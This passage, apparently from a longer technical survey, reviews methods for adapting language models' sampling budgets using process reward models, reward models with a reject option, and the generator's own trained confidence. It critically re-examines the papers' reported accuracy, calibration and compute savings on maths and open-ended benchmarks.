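A third PRM, ReasonEval, chose so poorly among candidates that extra draws often lowered accuracy. With R1-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, a single answer was correct 75.6% of the time, but the answer ReasonEval picked from 64 was correct only 62.8% of the time. The calibrated rule used 17% of the budget and reached 70.2%. The uncalibrated rule reached 71.9%, but only because it made fewer draws. When the selector is this poor, a better estimate of $p$ can lower accuracy, because the formula gives the most draws to the hardest problems.

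### Adjusting the budget during a solution

The method has a second version for beam search, in which the generator extends several partial solutions and the PRM's scores determine which to keep. When the estimated chance of success is high, the search can keep fewer partial solutions or try fewer continuations of each. Kristjan Greenewald, one of the researchers, is describing this version when he says in MIT News' *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems* that the adaptation happens "on the fly, as the problem is being solved". The best-of-n version sets its budget once, at the start.

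With R1-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, adaptive beam search solved 87.4% of the problems using 37% of the full search's computation, while the full search solved 82.8%. Park and colleagues could run each beam search experiment only once and applied the search only every fifth step, so the apparent gain in accuracy is uncertain.

### Predicting a whole distribution

Quantile regression requires the developer to choose the quantiles before training, and because the model learns each one separately, its 60% quantile can come out below its 50% quantile. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid both limitations by learning the entire distribution of $p$ for each problem. They use conditional optimal transport, which learns a mapping from one distribution to another that depends on the PRM's hidden state. In one dimension the optimal mapping never reverses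 the order of values, so it gives a valid quantile function that the developer can query at any level.

The number of draws can then depend on the whole distribution. If $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(M)}$ are its values at $M$ evenly spaced quantiles, the rule takes the smallest $n$ for which

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl[1-\bigl(1-p^{(m)}\bigr)^n\Bigr] \ge C.$$

In the earlier example, where $p$ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, this gives 38 draws, compared with 7 using the average success rate and 44 using the 10% quantile.

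With the Qwen PRM, the new method reduced the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH-500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for quantile regression. But the quantile regression in this comparison trained only one linear layer, and its Brier scores on AIME were between 0.27 and 0.33. Park and colleagues reported scores below 0.08 for their fine-tuned version. The two papers also report different uncalibrated scores, so their evaluations must differ, and it is unclear whether the new method beats the original one.

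With Math-Shepherd, both corrections made calibration on AIME much worse, raising the Brier score by an average of 52% and 62%. Ma and colleagues note that their method can't produce useful estimates when the underlying PRM's signals are unreliable, and that it is sensitive to differences between the training problems and new ones.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, use the uncertainty to stop early. Their model, BetaPRM, predicts a success probability $\mu$ for each step and a concentration $\kappa$ that expresses how reliable the prediction is. The standard deviation is

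$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

A step with $\mu = 0.8$ has a standard deviation of 0.20 if $\kappa$ is 3 and 0.05 if $\kappa$ is 63. The system generates candidates in batches and stops when a cautious score for the best candidate exceeds an optimistic score for every other candidate. Otherwise, it cuts off another promising candidate at a weak or uncertain step and generates new continuations from there.

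On four sets of mathematics problems with images, this method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than best-of-16 and was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate. Without early stopping, it was never more accurate than best-of-16 and was usually slightly less accurate, perhaps because the extra candidates gave an imperfect selector more chances to choose badly. The stopping rule tests whether one candidate is reliably ahead of the others, so it can stop sampling when all of them are wrong.

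### A reward model that can reject every answer

Essays and reviews have no final answer to check, so the decision to stop sampling depends on whether a draft is good enough. An ordinary reward model's scores don't measure this, because they have no fixed zero. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) add an "outside option" (a term from the economics of consumer choice) to the training data. The labeller sees two answers and can choose either one or reject both.

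If the answers have rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model assumes that the labeller chooses answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents rejecting both answers, which has a reward of zero. With rewards of 1 and 0, the labeller chooses the first answer 58% of the time and rejects both 21% of the time. With rewards of −2 and −3, the labeller rejects both 84% of the time. An ordinary reward model could not distinguish the two cases, because the first answer's reward is higher by 1 in both. With the option to reject, a reward above zero means a labeller would usually prefer the answer to rejecting it, so zero is a meaningful threshold on every prompt.

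Rho and Lee simulated the labellers. A 270-million-parameter Gemma model, fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, wrote two continuations for the opening of each of 12,000 negative reviews. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and rejecting both scored 0. Rho and Lee added random noise to all three scores and recorded the highest-scoring option as the labeller's choice. "Acceptable" therefore means only positive in tone. But human annotators have produced similar data. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset includes a label for cases where neither response is valid, though its creators used the label only to filter the data.

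With plain best-of-n and a threshold of zero, false acceptances rose from 104 at $n = 1$ to 210 at $n = 32$, while the average quality of the selected answers also rose. Rho and Lee attribute the extra errors to hard prompts, which matches the pattern in the earlier two-group example.

Rho and Lee's loop draws a batch of candidates, compares the best score so far with a threshold, and stops if it passes. The fast version keeps the threshold at zero. The strict version raises it as candidates accumulate, to 0.60 after 16 draws and 0.75 after 32. To set these values, Rho and Lee collected scores on hard prompts. If 98% of these scores are below zero, a single draw passes a threshold of zero 2% of the time, but the best of 32 passes 48% of the time. The strict version raises the threshold until the best of 32 also passes only 2% of the time.

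This calibration counts a prompt as hard only if the reward model gives very few of 150 answers a positive score. It therefore misses prompts on which the model regularly overrates bad answers, even though these most need a higher threshold.

The table compares best-of-32 with both versions, each using two batches of 16. The counts in each row, including bad answers correctly rejected, add up to 2,000, although the paper describes 1,000 test prompts.

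| Method | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Precision of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold zero | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 88.0% |
| Loop, strict version | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 94.3% |
| Loop, fast version | 1,510 | 225 | 73 | 87.0% |

The strict version reduced false acceptances by 70%, but it accepted only 66% of the good answers, down from 95%. It accepted 486 fewer good answers and 147 fewer bad ones. If the system returns no answer after a rejection, this is worthwhile only when a bad answer does at least 3.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. Most of the reduction in false acceptances probably comes from the higher threshold rather than the loop. The fair comparison would be best-of-32 with a threshold of 0.75, which the paper's table doesn't include.

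The fast version cut the average time per prompt by 23%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, with slightly more false acceptances than best-of-32. Its only chance to stop early came after 16 draws, so it could skip at most half of the 32. Two batches of 16 were still faster than the smaller batches that Rho and Lee tried, probably because each extra round adds waiting time.

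## Stopping on the generator's own confidence

A separate judge takes up memory and has to process every candidate from the beginning. A generator that assesses its own answers avoids most of this memory use and computation, because it has already processed the prompt and the answer and only has to generate a few more tokens.

### Would another attempt be better?

In *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, Llama 3.1 8B writes an answer and is then asked, "Would you do better if you started over?" Its confidence is the probability of "No" divided by the combined probability of "No" and "Yes". This estimates the chance that a new answer from the same model would not be clearly better.

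For the training data, the model wrote two answers to each of thousands of real user prompts, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them. If the scores differed by more than 0.01, the better answer was labeled "No" and the worse one "Yes". Otherwise the pair was a tie and both answers were labeled "No". About 40% of the pairs were ties, so 70% of the answers were labeled "No". The data also included copies of the answers cut off at random points, so that the model could learn to assess unfinished ones.

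The ties make this confidence useful for stopping. On an easy prompt, where nearly all the answers are equally good, the confidence should be close to 1. If the labels had forced a winner in every pair, it would be near 0.5, even though another draw couldn't help. But answers also tie when they are equally bad, so high confidence means only that another draw is unlikely to be better.

The system draws batches of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 answers and stops once any answer's confidence passes the threshold. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, where a single answer was correct 84.2% of the time. In every column, the generator's own confidence chose the final answer, so only the stopping rule differs.

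| Average draws (fixed n in brackets) | Fixed best-of-n | Stopping on ArmoRM's score | Stopping on own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (2) | 87.7% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| 4.1 (4) | 88.9% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| 6.9 (8) | 89.9% | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 (16) | 91.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

Stopping on the generator's confidence matched fixed best-of-8 with 2.2 draws on average. Stopping on ArmoRM's score was hardly better than a fixed number of draws, although ArmoRM was better at choosing among 16 answers (92.6% accuracy against 91.0%). ArmoRM's score probably worked poorly for stopping because the same raw score can mean different things on different prompts.

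In the paper's best-known result, an average of 1.2 draws achieves 74% of the improvement from 16. The version that achieved this also changes the sampling temperature, generating the first answer at temperature zero. That answer is probably more accurate than a random draw, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to stopping.

The system can also start 16 answers in parallel and abandon the weakest before they are finished. On AlpacaEval, dropping 12 of the 16 after 128 tokens reduced token use from 7,259 to 3,220 per prompt, while the win rate against GPT-4's answers fell from 33.8% to 33.2%. Plain best-of-8 used more tokens (3,629) and had a lower win rate (31.4%). Pruning earlier and more heavily, by keeping only one of the 16 answers after 64 tokens, gave about the same win rate as best-of-2 but used 50% more tokens.

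### Learning confidence from agreement

ArmoRM itself learned from about a million preferences and ratings. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, need no outside labels, because they train the model on the agreement among its own answers. The model answers each training question 32 times. After each answer, it receives the question "Is the answer correct?", and the probability of "Yes" is its initial confidence $c_i$. The training target for an answer $y$ is the share of the total confidence that belongs to samples with that answer:

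$$\mathrm{SSC}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

If four samples give 12, 12, 12 and 7 with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the target for 12 is $2.4/3.0 = 0.8$. After training, the model can estimate this from a single answer, using about as much compute as generating ten more tokens.

Training lowered the ECE in all 18 combinations of three small models and six datasets. It raised AUROC in 13 of them and lowered it in five. Some of the confidences were extremely poorly calibrated before training. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was right on 89% of GSM8K problems but had an ECE of 87 points, so it must have given "Yes" a probability near zero almost every time, possibly because the measure counts only the token "Yes" and doesn't compare it with "No".

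Huang and colleagues used this confidence in the basic stopping loop and set the threshold so that the average number of draws matched a budget. With a budget of 16, the loop beat best-of-16 by 0.6 to 16.8 points across nine combinations of model and dataset. With a budget of four, the difference ranged from −0.4 to 2.0 points.

The large gains at 16 may have little to do with stopping. In eight of the nine combinations, early stopping had exactly the same accuracy as a confidence-weighted vote over the samples, which would be very unlikely if the rule had usually returned a single confident answer. The threshold was probably so high that the loop rarely stopped early, so the program usually took a vote instead.

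Calibration training also made little difference to the choice of answers. With a budget of 16, early stopping on the untrained model's confidence came within 0.6 points of the trained version in eight of the nine combinations. Choosing the threshold to fit a budget already corrects for confidences that are consistently too high or too low, so the result depends on how well they rank the answers.

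The comparison with reward models is more convincing. Huang and colleagues used each trained model's confidence to choose among 16 answers, and compared this with using a reward model of about the same size. Over six combinations, choosing by confidence scored between 0.7 points lower and 1.9 points higher than the reward model. A developer could therefore get similar accuracy without running a second model.

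### Combining confidence with agreement

If answers are short, a stopping rule can also count how often each one occurs. Adaptive-Consistency, a method from 2023, stops once the most common answer is unlikely to lose its lead. If the two most common answers have occurred $v_1$ and $v_2$ times, it calculates

$$P = \frac{\int_0^{1/2} x^{v_2}(1-x)^{v_1}\,dx}{\int_0^{1} x^{v_2}(1-x)^{v_1}\,dx}.$$

$P$ is the probability that the leading answer is really the more common of the two, assuming every split between them was equally likely at the start. With a threshold of 0.95, the loop stops after four identical answers, where $P$ is 0.97. If one of the first four answers differs, the loop continues until the count is 6–1.

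Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, add the confidence of each answer. They assume that there are $K$ possible answers, one of them correct. An answer with confidence $C_t$ is correct with that probability, and the remaining probability is split equally among the other $K-1$. The score of a candidate answer $a$ after several draws $R_1, R_2, \dots$ is then

$$s(a) = \prod_{t:\,R_t = a} C_t \;\prod_{t:\,R_t \ne a} \frac{1-C_t}{K-1}.$$

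CGES divides each score by the sum of the scores to get a posterior probability for each answer, and it stops sampling when the highest probability passes a threshold. Suppose $K$ is 5 and the generator gives the answer 12 twice, with confidence 0.3 each time, and 15 once, with confidence 0.9. A majority vote picks 12, but CGES gives 15 a probability of 0.86.

The result depends heavily on $K$, which has no obvious value when the answer can be any number. If two samples give the same answer, each with a confidence of 0.3, the posterior probability of that answer is 0.42 when $K$ is 5 and 0.95 when $K$ is 100.

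Aghazadeh and colleagues prove that if their assumptions hold, the posterior probability of the correct answer approaches 1 as the number of draws grows. They also prove a less reassuring result for noisy confidence, assuming that right and wrong answers to a given question have the same distribution of confidence. If the confidences are mostly above $1/K$, the posterior settles on the generator's most common answer, as a majority vote would, and approaches certainty even if that answer is wrong. A rarer correct answer can win only if the confidences are mostly below $1/K$, because each draw of an answer then counts as evidence against that answer. In the example with 12 and 15, by contrast, the minority answer wins because its confidence is higher. That helps only if the generator tends to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones to the same question.

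The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer, so it required no extra prompt. The table gives averages over the five sets.

| Method | Draws | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 16 | 16.0 | 73.61% |
| Stop when a batch of four agrees | 9.0 | 73.59% |
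| CGES, low threshold | 4.9 | 73.55% |
| CGES, high threshold | 7.7 | 73.62% |

The 69% saving in the paper's abstract comes from the low threshold. On each test set, this was the lowest threshold that matched majority voting, or the highest one tested if none did. A developer wouldn't know that threshold in advance, so the high threshold's saving of about half is a safer estimate. Most of the difference comes from GPQA, where the loop made 2.1 draws with the low threshold and 10.5 with the high one.

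Aghazadeh and colleagues also tried a process reward model with 72 billion parameters as the source of confidence. With the low threshold, it reduced the draws on GSM8K from 4.5 to 2.6. On MATH-500 it reached 83.0% accuracy with 4.3 draws, compared with 82.2% for a majority vote over 16. On GPQA it needed more draws than token probabilities, and over all five sets it saved no draws. Although this judge was ten times the generator's size, it was clearly better only on the kind of problem it was trained on.

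### Weighted votes after calibration training

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, use reinforcement learning to train a model to state a confidence from 1 to 10 with each answer. The model gets a reward for a correct answer, and another for stating a confidence above 5 when it is right, or 5 or below when it is wrong. It also gets a bonus for solving a question that the original model answered wrong in all ten attempts, and a penalty for answering wrong one that the original always solved.

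Rewarding correctness as well as calibration prevents a model from becoming well calibrated by learning to give wrong answers and state low confidence in them. Something like this seems to have happened with an older method that rewarded only calibration. It gave Llama-3.2-3B the lowest ECE of any method on questions like those in training, but accuracy fell from 37% to 13%.

The stopping rule uses the Adaptive-Consistency formula but replaces the counts with sums of confidence scores, rescaled so that a score of 10 becomes 1. Four matching answers with a confidence of 0.9 and one different answer with 0.2 give $P = 0.94$, compared with 0.89 for a plain count of 4–1. Without the different answer, the weighted rule gives 0.96 and the plain count gives 0.97. The benefit therefore comes mainly from giving less weight to low-confidence answers that disagree with the majority.

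For each rule, Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that matched the accuracy of a 64-vote majority. The generator was Qwen2.5-VL-7B after calibration training.

| Questions | Adaptive-Consistency | Confidence-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 13.7 draws | 10.9 draws |
| Other text questions | 12.9 draws | 5.2 draws |
| Questions with images | 15.2 draws | 7.1 draws |

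The paper highlights a saving of up to 12-fold over 64 draws, but counting answers alone achieved much of that. On the other text questions, adding confidence reduced the remaining draws by 60%. Without the calibration training, weighting by confidence had little advantage over counting. Even with the training, the advantage was small when the loop could make fewer than eight draws.

The loop drew more answers mainly on the questions where more answers helped. On questions where it stopped within four draws, voting over 64 answers would have changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. On the remaining questions, such a vote raised accuracy from 49.0% to 54.5%.

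### Stopping a chain of revisions

A generator can also revise its previous answer instead of starting over. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *SVR*, train a model to write a verdict on each attempt ("correct", "incorrect" or "unsure") and a confidence from 0 to 1. If the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the model receives the problem again, with its last solution and its assessment of it, and makes another attempt, up to a limit of ten.

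In training, the model always makes three attempts. The reward favours correct answers, successful corrections and calibrated confidence, with an extra penalty for confidently approving a wrong answer. The extra penalty makes sense because approving a wrong answer ends the chain, while rejecting a right one only leads to another attempt.

But each revision replaces the previous answer, so another attempt can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On GSM8K, requiring a second attempt at every problem lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 68.2%. Over ten required attempts, the model found the correct answer to 92.5% of the problems at some point, but only 73.6% of its final answers were correct. Stopping at the right time therefore improves accuracy as well as saving computation.

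On seven sets of mathematics problems, SVR with the small model Qwen3.5-2B averaged 56.3% accuracy with 3.0 attempts. No fixed number of attempts did better than 45.0%. A majority vote over ten independent answers from a version of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached 56.4% but used twice as many tokens.

Both parts of the assessment, the verdict and the confidence, were useful. A version that produced only a verdict reached 52.9% with the same number of attempts, and one that produced only a confidence reached 48.2% with twice as many.

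The threshold of 0.85 was also the best of the ten that Chen and colleagues tried on these problem sets, and 0.90 was 4.4 points worse. Some of that gap is probably noise, because the chains of revisions must have differed between runs, even though the model always chose its most likely token. If the chains had been identical, a stricter threshold could not have made the system stop sooner, yet the average number of tokens fell when the threshold rose from 0.50 to 0.65.

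The next table shows how reliable the decisions to stop before the tenth attempt were. The error rates are derived from the paper's figures.

| Problems | Stopped early | Wrong among those | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 90% | 6% | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 100% | 19% | 0.51 |
| MATH-500 | 91% | 26% | 0.65 |
| OlympiadBench | 80% | 48% | 0.67 |
| MinervaMath | 98% | 54% | 0.54 |

If the model's confidence were calibrated, at most 15% of these answers would be wrong. Only Countdown meets that standard, and its answers are easy to check because the model only has to redo the arithmetic. On GSM8K, the model approved nearly every first attempt, and its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

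### What trained confidence tracks

The main objection to all these methods is that a model tends to miss its own mistakes when it checks its own answers. Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with this: they found that judging helps least when a model judges its own answers.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a generator gives the correct answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 80% of the time, and that its confidence in each answer equals how often it gives that answer. With a threshold of 0.7, an uncapped loop rejects every correct answer and always returns the wrong one, so it does worse than a single draw. A separate judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones would return the correct answer 69% of the time. If the generator instead gave the correct answer 80% of the time, a loop using its own confidence would always return the correct answer. When confidence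 matches frequency in this way, the loop is a substitute for majority voting that takes less compute but also favors the most common answer even when it is wrong.

Training on true outcomes might be expected to fix this. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested how far it does. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. They then compared the predictions with that probability, which they call accuracy, and with the model's consistency:

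$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability, whether or not it is correct.

The test questions came from different categories than the training questions. The models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy before training and 0.73 after. Whether the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy or with consistency depended on the subject. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the predictions were much too high on many questions for which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

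When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their predictions again tracked consistency. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the predictions tracked consistency rather than accuracy. Yax and colleagues suggest that training lets a model predict its accuracy on familiar kinds of question, while on unfamiliar ones it can only use how consistent its answers are.

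This is indirect evidence about stopping, because the models gave their confidence before answering and did no written reasoning. A model that rereads a finished solution might notice an arithmetic slip. The result probably applies most directly to factual questions, which have no steps to check. SVR's good results on Countdown and poor results on MinervaMath both fit this, although MinervaMath involves calculation too.

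The good GSM8K results in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* don't show that the model can detect its consistent mistakes. It had trained on ordinary user prompts and still chose well among solutions to mathematics problems, but favouring typical answers would also raise accuracy on problems it usually gets right. In Huang and colleagues' method, the training target prevents the model from learning to detect such mistakes, because an answer that all 32 samples share has a target of 1 even if it is wrong.

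Confidence that tracks consistency can still save computation. If a generator always gives the same wrong answer, more draws won't help, so it makes sense to stop after the first. Problems arise when a developer treats the confidence as a probability of being correct, or when the generator occasionally finds the right answer and the rule discards it. A separate judge can help in the second case if it makes different mistakes from the generator.

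### Tasks where answers can be compared

Counting agreement requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for an option letter, a yes or no, or a number, and fairly easy for a formula if the comparison treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, but a developer can run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

Essays, advice and summaries have no such test, because two good answers may have almost no sentences in common. To work on them, Adaptive-Consistency, CGES and the confidence-weighted rule need another way to group similar answers. Huang and colleagues' method needs comparable answers only during training. After that, the model can give a confidence for any single answer, but they tested it only on questions with short answers, so it is unclear whether the confidence would be meaningful for an essay.

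A generator can be trained to predict whether a new attempt would be better for any kind of text, because the training data need only a preference between two answers. On AlpacaEval, whose prompts are mostly open-ended, using the generator's confidence to choose the best of 16 answers raised the win rate to 33.8%, from 21.2% for a single answer. That test covered choosing and pruning, but the tests of the stopping rule used GSM8K, where every answer is a number.
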